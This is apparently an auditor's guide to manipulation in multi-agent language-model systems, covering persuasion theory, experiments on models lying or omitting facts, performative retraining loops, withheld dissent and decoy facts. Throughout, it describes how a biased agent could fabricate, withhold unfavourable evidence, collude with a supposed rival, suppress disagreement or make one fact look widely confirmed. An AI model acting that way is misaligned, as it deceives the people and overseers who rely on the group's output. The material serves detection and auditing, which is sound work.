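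Opposed interests help when, whatever the truth is, some agent gains from revealing it. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if every possible truth has a sender who wants it known. Even fierce rivals may not meet this condition. If the company could also keep the work in house, the agents for A and B would both prefer to stay silent about a defect that the two suppliers share, and they could do so without contacting each other.

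Gentzkow and Kamenica ask what happens when rivals choose which tests to run. In one example, two drug firms each decide whether to publish tests of their own drug. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any customer. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy the better one only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well. If neither firm tests, each sells to 25% of customers, and if both test, each sells to 34%. But a firm that tests alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%. Each firm sells more by not testing, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the firms had coordinated, both would have published their tests. And if each firm could also test its competitor's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium without coordination.

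Rival senders never reveal less than they would by coordinating, whatever their preferences, if each one alone can produce any more informative outcome that the whole group could produce. When this general condition fails, competition can make readers worse informed. The supplier team doesn't meet it, because each agent searches a different set of documents. The company should let the agents for A and B open the same files and run the same checks on both suppliers.

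That may still not be enough in a shared store. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the senders act at the same moment, but agents that write in turn may keep quiet because an entry would prompt others to reveal more. The model also leaves out lying and hiding a rival's evidence among useless messages, which is easy if a search returns only the five newest matches. When rivals can misreport but lose something by doing so, Vaccari (2023) finds that the outcomes best for the decision maker depend on implausible beliefs, such as the belief that a sender who acts unexpectedly has harmed itself on purpose.

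Agents collude when some of them coordinate towards a result that conflicts with the group's assigned goal. An agent that would otherwise have exposed a distortion may then stay silent. If the agents for A and B share in each other's gains, neither has a reason to reveal information that would reduce their combined gains. An auditor should look on the map for private paths between supposed rivals and check whether their payoffs are opposed. An agreement alone doesn't prove harm, since coordination between the drug firms would have helped customers.

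### How well the models fit language-model agents

The theory assumes senders that pursue their payoffs skilfully and readers that update correctly. Recent experiments suggest that language models often do neither.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the sender's role in the cheap-talk game described above and collected 39,569 responses. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, instead of giving only an interval. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 for uninformative messages to 1 for fully revealing ones, the seven models that kept to the message format averaged 0.82 at the largest bias, where theory predicts 0.18. The results were almost the same whether the models were told to maximise their own payoff or to be honest.

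A constant exaggeration of 0.12 misleads readers by that full amount unless they know about it and can subtract it. So for these models, telling readers about the bias may help more than the theory suggests.

Models may be capable of strategic vagueness. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, while the other four almost never did. Vagueness also didn't help the senders in this experiment, because the receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to their messages. The study can't show what the same models would do with a reader they could fool.

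In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had one language model, the sender, describe a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another, the receiver. Each case had 12 or 24 attributes, half of which could be checked. The receiver could make only a few checks, and the sender was penalised if one exposed a lie. Mahmud and colleagues also tested two other sets of rules with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. When there were no checks and no penalty for any claim, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. When the receiver was given the true value of everything the sender mentioned, fabrication largely disappeared, but the sender left out unfavourable attributes instead. The receiver judged best when it was given the true values and worst when there were no checks.

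Those shifts go in the direction the theory predicts, but receivers showed little of the scepticism that should force senders to disclose everything. In the main 24-attribute games, at least three of the five models, when acting as receivers, assumed that missing attributes had almost exactly their average value, as if the omission were uninformative. This may be partly reasonable, because each claim lowered the sender's payoff, which gave senders an innocent reason to say less. Withholding attributes also had a downside for senders, as Gemini 3 Flash left out the most and ranked fourth of five in that role.

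Gemini 3 Flash was also the best receiver, while Kimi K2 Thinking was the second-best sender but only the fourth-best receiver. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models better at one role are generally worse at the other. This pattern is tentative because it comes from five models, all since superseded, but it is a reason not to choose a reviewer agent for its ability to write convincing reports.

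Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, show that rewarding a model for persuasion can be enough to make it more persuasive. They built environments from human debates and used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train senders whose reward depended on how far the receiver's position moved. Even a small, three-billion-parameter model became much more persuasive. This setup matches Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory less closely than it seems to, because the sender saw the truth before writing and couldn't commit to a test in advance. Hasani Balyani and colleagues prefer cheap talk as a model of language-model advisers for this reason. An agent in a shared store comes closer to the persuasion model when it has to choose a tool call before seeing the result and the log preserves both the call and the result.

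Models also differ in how well they can work out the theory's answers. *Information Bargaining* (2025) compared five models' answers with known theoretical results in 62 settings. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, both reasoning models, matched the results closely enough to pass.

The theory fits AI agents least well in its assumptions about readers. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, readers can't be fooled on average, which is why 60% is the most the agent can achieve. But Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that selected true statements could lead models to accept rumours that those statements did not establish. Twelve of 14 models accepted them more than 65% of the time, often with high confidence. Acceptance stayed above 50% after a majority vote of five agents, and also when a judge model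 reviewed the same evidence. Since real readers may be easier to persuade than the theory allows, the gain an auditor calculates from it is a starting point and may be too low.

### A checklist for each agent

1. **Payoff:** Write down which results the agent's instructions and training reward. For each distortion, estimate how much it raises the chance of those results, and subtract the expected penalty. Look closely at decisions that flip at a threshold, where a small slant can change everything.
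2. **Reach:** Take from the map the number of drafts the entry can change, and estimate how often readers copy it. In the voting example, a false vote is worth 21 points to the agent and a fully copied false entry is worth 50.
3. **Verifiability:** Ask whether readers can check each claim at a reasonable cost, whether they can tell that something is missing, and who chose the test. A digital signature doesn't settle any of this. As *PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own proof, points out, it proves who sent a claim, and the sender may be the one lying.
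4. **Readers' knowledge:** Find out whether readers know the agent's stake, what evidence it could have found and which tests it ran. Then run the job with and without that information to see whether their drafts change.

Suppose the deliveries agent gains if B is chosen, writes the summary that all three agents load, and cites no sources, while the other two don't know its instructions. Each of these four conditions gives it a reason to distort the summary. Telling the others about its stake lowers the chance that B is chosen to 71% at best, and only if they act on what they know. Removing the stake lowers it to 50%, however the others read the summary.

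## Checking what happens when models retrain on data they have changed

The gains in the previous section come from a single decision, but many systems run for years. Developers retrain these systems' models on data that the models' earlier outputs helped produce. If the supplier company's agents recommend B and B gets the order, most of next year's delivery records will be about B. Those records can be accurate and still depend on what the agents recommended. An auditor who sees shared data drift therefore has to check whether ordinary retraining would have caused the same drift without manipulation.

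The *performative effect* of a model is the change in future data caused by deploying it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app and a crowd leaving a concert. The app predicts that a small country road will be fastest, so many drivers take it and it becomes congested. The prediction is now wrong, although nobody tried to mislead the app.

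Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the theory of performative prediction for a single model in 2020. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended it to several models that jointly change the data. In one of its examples, several mapping apps forecast travel times, drivers choose routes using the forecasts, and all the apps then observe the same travel times. Each app's new data therefore depends on its competitors' models as well as its own.

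### Stable and Nash equilibria

Let $\theta_i$ be agent $i$'s model. The *distribution map* $D(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n)$ gives the distribution of data when all $n$ models are in use. Agent $i$ has a loss $\ell_i(\theta_i, z)$, which is low when its model does well on a data point $z$.

In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each model fits the data that the group has produced:

$$\theta_i^* \in \arg\min_{\theta_i} E_{z \sim D(\theta_1^*, \dots, \theta_n^*)}[\ell_i(\theta_i, z)]$$

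Retraining any of the models on this data gives the same model back. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each agent also takes account of its own effect on the data:

$$\theta_i^* \in \arg\min_{\theta_i} E_{z \sim D(\theta_1^*, \dots, \theta_i, \dots, \theta_n^*)}[\ell_i(\theta_i, z)]$$

The formulas differ only in whether the data changes when agent $i$ considers a different model.

### Two apps that forecast the same delay

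Let $z$ be the average delay on a city's roads on one morning, in minutes, compared with a typical morning. Two apps publish forecasts $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Suppose that a forecast of long delays sends drivers onto narrow back streets, where they hold each other up, so the mean delay is

$$m = 1 + a(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$$

Each app minimises $\tfrac12(z-\theta_i)^2$, so retraining sets its forecast to the mean of the latest data. If every forecast starts at zero, the forecasts develop like this:

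| Round of retraining | One app, $a = 0.6$ | Two apps, $a = 0.6$ | Two apps, $a = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 3.64 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 25.96 | 2.48 |
| Settles at | 2.5 | Never settles | 2.5 |

With $n$ identical apps, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $na$. An app with $a = 0.6$ is therefore stable when its developer tests it alone but becomes unstable once a similar competitor launches. At $a = 0.3$, a third app would raise the equilibrium from 2.5 to 10, and a fourth would prevent the forecasts from settling.

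If forecasts of long delays instead keep drivers at home, $a$ is negative and the apps overcorrect. At $a = -0.6$, two apps forecast 1, then −0.2, then 1.24, and the swings keep growing. If each app moves its forecast only halfway to the new mean, the forecasts quickly settle at about 0.45. At $a = +0.6$, moving halfway slows the growth of the forecasts but doesn't stop it.

### When the apps prefer short delays

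Suppose each app also benefits when delays are short, perhaps because its operator earns a bonus for faster journeys. Its loss becomes $\tfrac12(z-\theta_i)^2 + z$. This doesn't affect an app that simply retrains, because retraining treats the data as fixed, so the extra $z$ adds the same amount to the loss whatever the app forecasts. At $a = 0.3$, the stable point is still 2.5.

An app that takes account of its own effect does better by forecasting low. If the variance of $z$ is constant, the app's expected loss is $\tfrac12(m-\theta_i)^2 + m$ plus a constant, and setting the derivative to zero gives

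$$\theta_i = m - \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Narang and colleagues split this derivative into the change in loss on fixed data, here $\theta_i - m$, and the change in loss from the forecast's effect on the data, here $a(m - \theta_i) + a$. Retraining brings only the first part to zero. At the stable point, the second part is 0.3, so either app could cut its loss by lowering its forecast slightly.

At $a = 0.3$, an app that does this forecasts 0.43 minutes less than the mean delay. The results depend on how many apps do it and whether they coordinate:

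| What the apps do | Forecasts | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Both fit the data | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One allows for its effect, the other fits the data | 1.75 and 2.18 | 2.18 |
| Both allow for their own effects (Nash equilibrium) | 1.43 and 1.43 | 1.86 |
| Both minimise their combined loss | −1.25 and −1.25 | 0.25 |

This separates passive feedback from strategic shaping. With forecasts of zero, the mean delay would be 1 minute. Passive feedback raises it to 2.5 minutes, and strategic shaping then lowers it by 0.64. If the loss didn't favor short delays, the Nash equilibrium would also be 2.5 minutes, so that preference explains the whole difference in this example. In general, an agent can also gain by making the data easier to predict, even if it has no other stake in what the data shows.

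The low forecasts are strategic shaping, but whether they are manipulation depends on what the forecasts are for. The delay records remain accurate, and drivers spend less time in traffic. But if the apps save their forecasts in a shared store and other agents read them as honest estimates, those agents will underestimate every delay by 0.43 minutes. Collusion increases the error, leaving the last pair of forecasts 1.5 minutes below the delay drivers experience.

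An app can reach the Nash equilibrium without planning to. Narang and colleagues describe a method in which each agent varies its model slightly, observes its own loss after deployment, and adjusts the model in the direction that lowers the loss, without needing to know how the data responds. The method is slow and is guaranteed to work only in well-behaved games, but a developer who chooses between releases by their results after launch is doing something similar. An auditor should therefore ask whether developers fit each model to data they have already collected or select it by its results after launch.

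The strategic agent doesn't always benefit most. In the second row of the table, the passive app has the lower loss because it gets the shorter delays without having to be inaccurate. Narang and colleagues found the opposite in a simulation of two ride-hailing platforms, based on Uber and Lyft data from Boston. A platform that accounted for feedback earned more when its competitor ignored feedback than when both accounted for it. Those platforms competed for the same passengers, whereas both apps in the example want shorter delays. The simulation also assumed how demand responds to price.

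### When retraining settles

Narang and colleagues give a general condition for retraining to converge. Suppose the losses are separable, meaning that each depends on other agents' models only through the data. On any fixed data, each agent's expected loss must curve upwards everywhere, with curvature of at least $\alpha$. Let $\beta_i$ limit how fast the slope of agent $i$'s loss changes with the data, and let $\gamma_i$ limit how fast its data changes with the group's models. Then define

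$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \left(\frac{\beta_i \gamma_i}{\alpha}\right)^2}$$

If $\rho < 1$, exactly one stable equilibrium exists, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most $\rho$. For the two apps, $\rho = 2a$, which is 0.6 in the case that settles and 1.2 in the case that doesn't. If $\rho > 1$, a stable equilibrium may not exist. The two apps do have one when $a = 0.6$, with both forecasting −5, but retraining moves them away from it.

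A Nash equilibrium is harder to guarantee. Exactly one exists if $\rho < \tfrac12$ and a further monotonicity condition holds on how the agents' models affect one another's losses through the data. These conditions are not necessary, since the apps at $a = 0.3$ have a single Nash equilibrium even though $\rho = 0.6$.

A single number also can't show which agents affect which others. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) replace it with a matrix $\Gamma$, whose entry $\Gamma_{ij}$ is an upper bound on how far a change in agent $j$'s model can move agent $i$'s next model. Retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium if the matrix's spectral radius, roughly the factor by which feedback grows per round in the long run, is below 1. Suppose four apps form a ring in which each affects only the next one's data, with strength 0.6. Narang and colleagues' number is 1.2,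 so their condition doesn't guarantee convergence, but the spectral radius is 0.6, so retraining converges.

This result assumes curved losses, no limits on the models' parameters, constant influences, and exact retraining on the full distribution of data. Outcomes above the threshold are less certain. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy systems in which any agents that learn only from their own observations keep losing at a steady rate for a period, which is longer for systems closer to the threshold. Pooling their observations would not remove the problem. These systems are a worst case, and others above the threshold can be harmless. If one app's forecasts raised delays with strength 0.6 and the other's lowered them with strength 0.6, the effects would cancel and both forecasts would settle at 1 by the second round. The spectral radius would still be 1.2, because the matrix records only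 the size of each effect.

A designer can lower the spectral radius by penalising each model for moving away from a fixed reference value. For two apps at $a = 0.6$, adding $\tfrac14(\theta_i - 1)^2$ to each loss lowers the spectral radius from 1.2 to 0.8. Retraining is then stable, but the forecasts settle at 5 minutes when the mean delay is 7. An auditor could easily mistake this permanent two-minute error for strategic shaping.

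### How more agents can lead to chaos

In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study agents that adjust their models a little at a time. The agents predict the same outcome, as hedge funds do when they forecast a price, and their predictions push the outcome in the opposite direction. Each agent has an influence, comparable to a fund's capital, and $L$ is the total influence. For fixed influences, the agents converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough and not too unequal, and some technical conditions hold.

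For a fixed learning rate, however, the system becomes chaotic once $L$ exceeds what Piliouras and Yu call a carrying capacity. Some pairs of starting points then produce paths that repeatedly come very close together and separate again. $L$ can exceed the carrying capacity because a few agents are very influential or because many agents with little influence have joined, even if each is cautious. The proof covers models with two features, a learning rate shared by all agents, one particular update rule and a condition on how the features are correlated.

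In their simulation, the models behaved chaotically at $L = 14$ with a learning rate of 0.05, even when the agents worked from noisy samples. The formula behind the simulation implies that the stable point stops attracting nearby models at an $L$ of about 8.5. Halving the learning rate raises that limit to about 18. Honest agents that update too aggressively for the size of the group can therefore cause irregular swings in shared data, so such swings are not evidence of an attacker.

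### Stability without limits on influence

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that a weaker kind of stability is possible no matter how strongly the models affect the data. One of its examples can be pictured as a road that is either congested (1) or clear (0). If the forecast is ½ or lower, everyone takes the road and congests it, and if the forecast is higher, everyone avoids it. No single forecast is stable, and an app that retrains only on the latest data alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. If the app retrains on all the data so far, its forecasts approach ½.

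The general result concerns *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If every agent uses such an algorithm, the agents can pick one past round at random and all deploy their models from that round. On the data this mixture produces, no agent could do noticeably better on average by switching to one fixed model. The result requires bounded losses and algorithms that make no random choices, but no assumption about the distribution map. It applies to the mixture of past models and doesn't show that the latest models have settled.

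A stable outcome can still be bad. Suppose the two apps at $a = 0.6$ can only publish forecasts between 0 and 10. Retraining moves both forecasts to 10, where they stay because no permitted forecast fits better, and the mean delay is 13 minutes. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier examples in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss. Their definition of stability also ignores each agent's own effect on the data, so an agent may still gain by shaping it.

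Data from outside the loop can help too. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), which covers language models among other cases, cites findings that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise such loops. For language-model agents, the thresholds above are mainly a guide to what to measure, because the loss of a large neural network doesn't have the simple curved shape that the convergence proofs require.

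### What an auditor can estimate

The simplest estimate comes from the retraining log. With two apps at $a = 0.3$, successive changes in the forecasts are 1, 0.6 and 0.36, a ratio of 0.6. At $a = 0.6$, they are 1, 1.2 and 1.44, a ratio of 1.2. A ratio that stays above 1 is a warning that the forecasts may not converge, but a few rounds of growth are weak evidence, since Mahrous and Di Pietro show that some stable systems drift further from equilibrium before they converge. The log also shows only the apps' combined effect, because both apps publish the same forecast after the first round.

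Past correlations don't show how much forecasts affect delays, because heavy rain raises both and makes the forecasts look more influential than they are. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore describe estimating $\Gamma$ as a causal problem. The auditor needs to change one model at random and see what happens to the data. One of Narang and colleagues' algorithms compares data gathered with and without small random changes to the models and estimates each agent's influence from the difference.

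Such tests can take a long time. Suppose the auditor adds half a minute to one app's forecasts on randomly chosen days and holds the other app's model fixed. At $a = 0.3$, the mean delay rises by 0.15 minutes. If daily delays have a standard deviation of one minute, the auditor needs about 700 days with the change and 700 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Adding a full minute instead cuts this to about 175 days each, but gives drivers worse forecasts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a similar test for yes-or-no outcomes, which developers can run while labelling data, before they train a model. It also identifies settings where the test would need too many samples to be practical.

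Another approach is to keep part of the population outside the model's influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews this and other methods, including CheckerBoard, which tests whether the model or something external caused the data to drift. Keeping a group separate is difficult in traffic, because drivers who never open the app still share the roads with those who do.

The auditor can check for a stable equilibrium by refitting each model on the data that the current group has produced and seeing whether the model changes. A Nash equilibrium is harder to verify because the auditor has to know how the data would change under models that nobody has deployed. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) provides confidence intervals for both cases. For stable equilibria, the method uses data from repeated retraining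 and assumes that the models' combined influence is below Narang and colleagues' threshold. For Nash equilibria, it first fits a model of the distribution map, so the result depends on how accurate that model is.

An auditor who has estimated $a$ can roughly measure an agent's stake from the gap between forecasts and data. If the loss is $\tfrac12(z-\theta_i)^2 + wz$, the Nash gap is $wa/(1-a)$, so a gap of 0.43 at $a = 0.3$ implies $w = 1$. The auditor should wait until the forecasts have settled, because honest agents also produce a gap in early rounds. In round 2, two honest apps at $a = 0.3$ forecast 1.6 and produce a mean of 1.96, a gap of 0.36, which is almost as large as the strategic one. The honest gap shrinks with each round, while a gap caused by a penalty or a stake remains. If the auditor can then remove the stake and let the models settle again, the gap should close if it was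 strategic but remain if a penalty caused it.

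## Measuring how selective sharing and silence change the group's answer

To measure how much selective sharing and silence change a joint output, an auditor has to know what the group would have decided without them. The usual baseline test takes tasks with known answers and runs each one in three ways:

1. One agent gets all the evidence and answers alone.
2. Each agent answers from its own evidence, and the aggregation rule combines the answers.
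3. The agents share evidence, read each other's entries and then answer, and the same rule combines the answers.

A test for manipulation needs a fourth run, in which one agent gains from a particular result. Suppose the supplier team's results look like this:

| Run | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 90% |
| Independent votes | 60% |
| Discussion, no agent has a stake | 72% |
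| Discussion, one agent gains from B | 58% |

When all agents are honest, discussion raises the group's score 12 points above independent voting, but the group still scores 18 points below a single well-informed agent. The biased agent lowers the group's score by another 14 points, which makes discussion slightly worse than independent voting. An auditor who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute the full 32-point gap to the biased agent, though 18 points of it are present even when every agent is honest.

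Most published experiments stop after the third run. Their agents have no motive to mislead, so the results show weaknesses that a biased agent could exploit, but not whether a biased agent would exploit them.

### Tasks that only pooled evidence can solve

In a *hidden-profile* task, every member of a group gets a common set of facts that favours a wrong option. Each member also gets private facts, which point to the right option once the group pools them. Nobody tells the members that their information differs. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced these tasks in 1985 to study human groups.

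*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies, that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts make the bridge and the tunnel unsafe, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

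Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Discussion did help, as accuracy beforehand ranged from 8% to 22% depending on the model. Human groups had the same difficulty on three of the tasks, where their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

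The 50-point gap is not an estimate for ordinary work. Li and colleagues generated 57 of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved without them. In an ordinary notes file, the facts that everyone knows often point to the right answer, so silence about the rest does less harm.

Much of the loss happens because agents never state what they know. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), agents running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash discussed the HiddenBench tasks freely and stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full. This count comes from matching text, so it misses paraphrases. A separate reader answered correctly 25.6% of the time from the full transcript, 35.9% with no notes, and 89.7% with every fact.

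Silence is therefore a good way for an agent to hide a fact without being noticed, because honest agents leave out almost as much. Before treating a missing fact as suspicious, an auditor should measure how often neutral agents omit facts of the same kind.

Agents often share when prompted. When Imel and colleagues told agents to state their observations before recommending an option, the accuracy of a reader with the transcript rose from 31% to 56% for Llama-3.1-8B but didn't change detectably for Qwen2.5-7B. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that detects disagreement, repetition and early agreement, then picks an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain its disagreement or supply a new fact. Averaged over 12 models, the best controller reached 83% accuracy on HiddenBench, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. Removing the request for a quiet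 agent's evidence reduced accuracy most.

With this controller, groups did at least as well as a single fully informed agent for 11 of the 12 models, so the first run of the baseline test is a reference point, not an upper limit. The controller relies on agents answering its requests honestly, and Babu and colleagues didn't include an agent that preferred to withhold its evidence.

When a group falls short of the fully informed agent, the auditor still has to find out where the evidence was lost. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three causes, again with honest agents:

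- **The message format discards the evidence.** One agent knows which connector a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can truthfully report only a 50% chance of a match, and combining those reports reveals nothing. In a fuller version of this task, combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.
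- **The sender picks the wrong evidence.** An agent with a repair manual had to send entries without knowing which error code mattered. Under a tight length limit, the team solved 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent sent the code first, it solved all 100.
- **The reader misuses evidence it has received.** With a manual of 1,024 entries delivered in full, the reader answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 when it had more room to reason.

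A biased agent can use any of these to hide its bias. If the supplier team shares only scores out of ten, for example, nobody can tell whether a score is slanted or just a poor summary of good evidence.

### When agents hide their disagreement

An agent can also keep quiet about its conclusion. *Withholding* means publicly stating the majority's answer while privately giving a different one. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model a group that chooses between two options, one of them right. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement. A round works like this:

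1. Each agent reads the latest statements of at least three others and sees which answer the majority gives.
2. If the majority agrees with the agent's belief, the agent states that belief.
3. If the majority disagrees, the agent withholds with probability $c$ and states the majority's answer. With probability $a$, it then adopts that answer as its own belief.
4. An agent that states its own belief may reconsider it. The chance of this is $\rho$ times the share of visible statements that contradict the belief. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability $r$.

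Suppose almost everyone in a very large group is wrong and only 100 agents are right. Let $a = 0.5$, $\rho = 1$ and $r = 0.8$. The outcome depends on how often agents withhold:

| | $c = 0.4$ | $c = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agents at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Withhold, then adopt the wrong answer | −20 (of 40) | −35 (of 70) |
| Speak up, then change to the wrong answer | −12 (of 60) | −6 (of 30) |
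| Wrong agents who read a correct statement and change to the right answer | +48 | +24 |
| Correct agents after one round | 116 | 83 |

A correct agent that speaks up sees nothing but disagreement, so it reconsiders with probability $\rho$ and gets the answer wrong with probability $1 - r$. Its statement also wins over $\rho r$ wrong agents on average. The net gain per speaker is

$$\gamma = \rho r - \rho(1 - r) = \rho(2r - 1)$$

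which is 0.6 here and is called the *net correction rate*. Each agent that withholds costs the correct minority $a$ on average. In each round, the minority is therefore multiplied by

$$1 - ca + (1 - c)\gamma$$

It grows if $(1-c)\gamma$ is larger than $ca$. Solving for $c$ gives the critical withholding rate:

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$, $c^*$ is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. In the table, the minority grows by 16% at $c = 0.4$ and shrinks by 17% at $c = 0.7$. In the full model, agents read each other's statements with a one-round delay. This slows the growth to about 11% per round and the decline to about 13%, but doesn't change $c^*$.

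If agents never adopt an answer they merely stated, $a$ is zero and $c^*$ is 1, so a correct minority can recover at any withholding rate below 100%. If reconsidering is no better than guessing, $\gamma$ is zero or less and the minority can't recover even when everyone speaks up. At withholding rates above $c^*$, a group can end up right only if enough of its members start out right.

Judging by the model, a biased agent could protect a wrong majority without arguing for it. It would only have to make the other agents less willing to disagree, perhaps by writing in an entry that the team has already settled the question. Mansuri and colleagues didn't model or test such an agent.

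### What instructions and reasoning change

Mansuri and colleagues then estimated these rates for nine language models. In their main task, five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates. A shared briefing lists three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also hold three private findings, two for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so the evidence each one sees favours the weaker candidate by four to three. Only the pooled findings, or the larger set that a few informed agents hold, show who is stronger. In each of three rounds, an agent recommends a candidate and can reveal one private finding. The agent gives its private answer in response to a separate prompt.

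Some panels were told to answer honestly and that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement. Others received no instruction. A third set was told that the team valued agreement and would judge them partly on cohesion. Agents withheld least under the honesty instruction, more with no instruction, and most under the cohesion instruction. The further a panel's withholding rate was above its own critical rate, the less it gained from discussion. The cohesion instruction gave agents a motive to hide disagreement, but no agent had a motive to get the weaker candidate hired.

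To check that withholding causes the loss, the researchers replaced the agents' public answers in four models. When every agent had to state the visible majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When the researchers made every agent's private answer public, the gain rose only for gpt-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private.

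Models that reason before answering withheld less, but their withholding rates stayed above their critical rates under all three instructions. Their private answers tended to move to the majority's side along with their public ones, which raises $a$ and lowers $c^*$. When reasoning was switched off, or set as low as the model allowed, net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six models tested, but withholding did not change consistently.

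Reasoning models also tended to share findings that supported their own recommendation and withhold findings that pointed to the right candidate. The weaker gpt-4o-mini used evidence less well, but it shared more of the decisive findings and gained more from discussion. These agents had no stake in the outcome, so an auditor who sees one-sided entries from a reasoning model can't assume that the agent has one.

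The relationship between withholding and the gain from discussion also held on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses. It was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents combine several documents to answer a question. The model underestimates how often wrong majorities recover because it tracks only answers, while real agents sometimes persuade each other with evidence.

### How far to trust a "private" answer

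All these estimates depend on a private answer, which the model gives after being told that no other agent will see it. Mansuri and colleagues treat this answer as a measurement and don't claim that it reveals what the model believes.

Their count of withholding is also broader than the definition above. It compares an agent's public answer with its private answer from the previous round, so an agent that sincerely changes its mind after reading new evidence counts as withholding. In most of the rounds counted as withholding for reasoning models, the visible evidence and the new private answer both favored the majority's answer. Public and private answers from the same round differed mainly for gpt-4o-mini and under the cohesion instruction. An auditor should therefore compare answers from the same round and look separately at rounds in which new evidence appeared.

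Asking for both answers in one prompt also changes the estimate of $a$, because the private answer has usually not yet moved to the majority's side. The estimate of $c$ stays more stable. When the researchers tested their method on artificial logs with a withholding rate of exactly $c^*$, it placed the group on the correct side only about half the time, so a result close to the threshold should count as undecided.

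These experiments don't cover the case where a biased agent suspects that someone will read its private answer. Such an agent has a reason to repeat its public answer, so matching answers don't show that it is sincere, although a gap between the two can reveal hidden disagreement.

### True facts that mislead the final reader

Even when every fact is in the shared store, the agent that writes the final answer may weigh the facts badly or see only some of them. Imel and colleagues tested this with CrossProfile, a benchmark in which scripted agents state everything they know. In one task, a hospital chooses between three scanner suppliers on price, electrical safety and speed of repairs. Five facts support the best supplier and four are irrelevant. The other three are *decoys*, which are true and relevant but favour a competitor. One decoy is that the competitor passed every electrical safety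 inspection. The same company took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. If all the facts count equally, the best supplier leads by two points.

CrossProfile has 60 such sets of facts. In each set, the supporting facts, the decoys and the irrelevant facts are three separate groups, and each group is either shared by all four agents or private to one. This gives eight combinations per set, or 480 tasks in total. The final reader gets a list of facts, each tagged with the names of the agents who stated it.

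In the standard hidden-profile arrangement, each supporting fact is tagged with one agent's name and each decoy with four. A reader with the complete list was right only 54% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B, 56% with Llama-3.1-8B and 73% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Removing the tags raised accuracy by 14, 13 and 24 points respectively. Assigning the tags to facts at random, without changing the order of the list, raised it by 13 points for both Qwen and Llama. The readers gave extra weight to facts with many names, although those facts had many names only because the researchers had given them to every agent.

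Removing tags doesn't always improve accuracy. It lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points when the supporting facts were widely held and the decoys were private. Agreement between agents is useful evidence if each found the fact separately, but a list of names doesn't show whether they did.

No agent in CrossProfile tries to exploit this, but an agent promoting supplier B could post a true fact in B's favour and get the other two agents to repeat it in their own notes. The fact would then appear under three agents' names despite having only one source.

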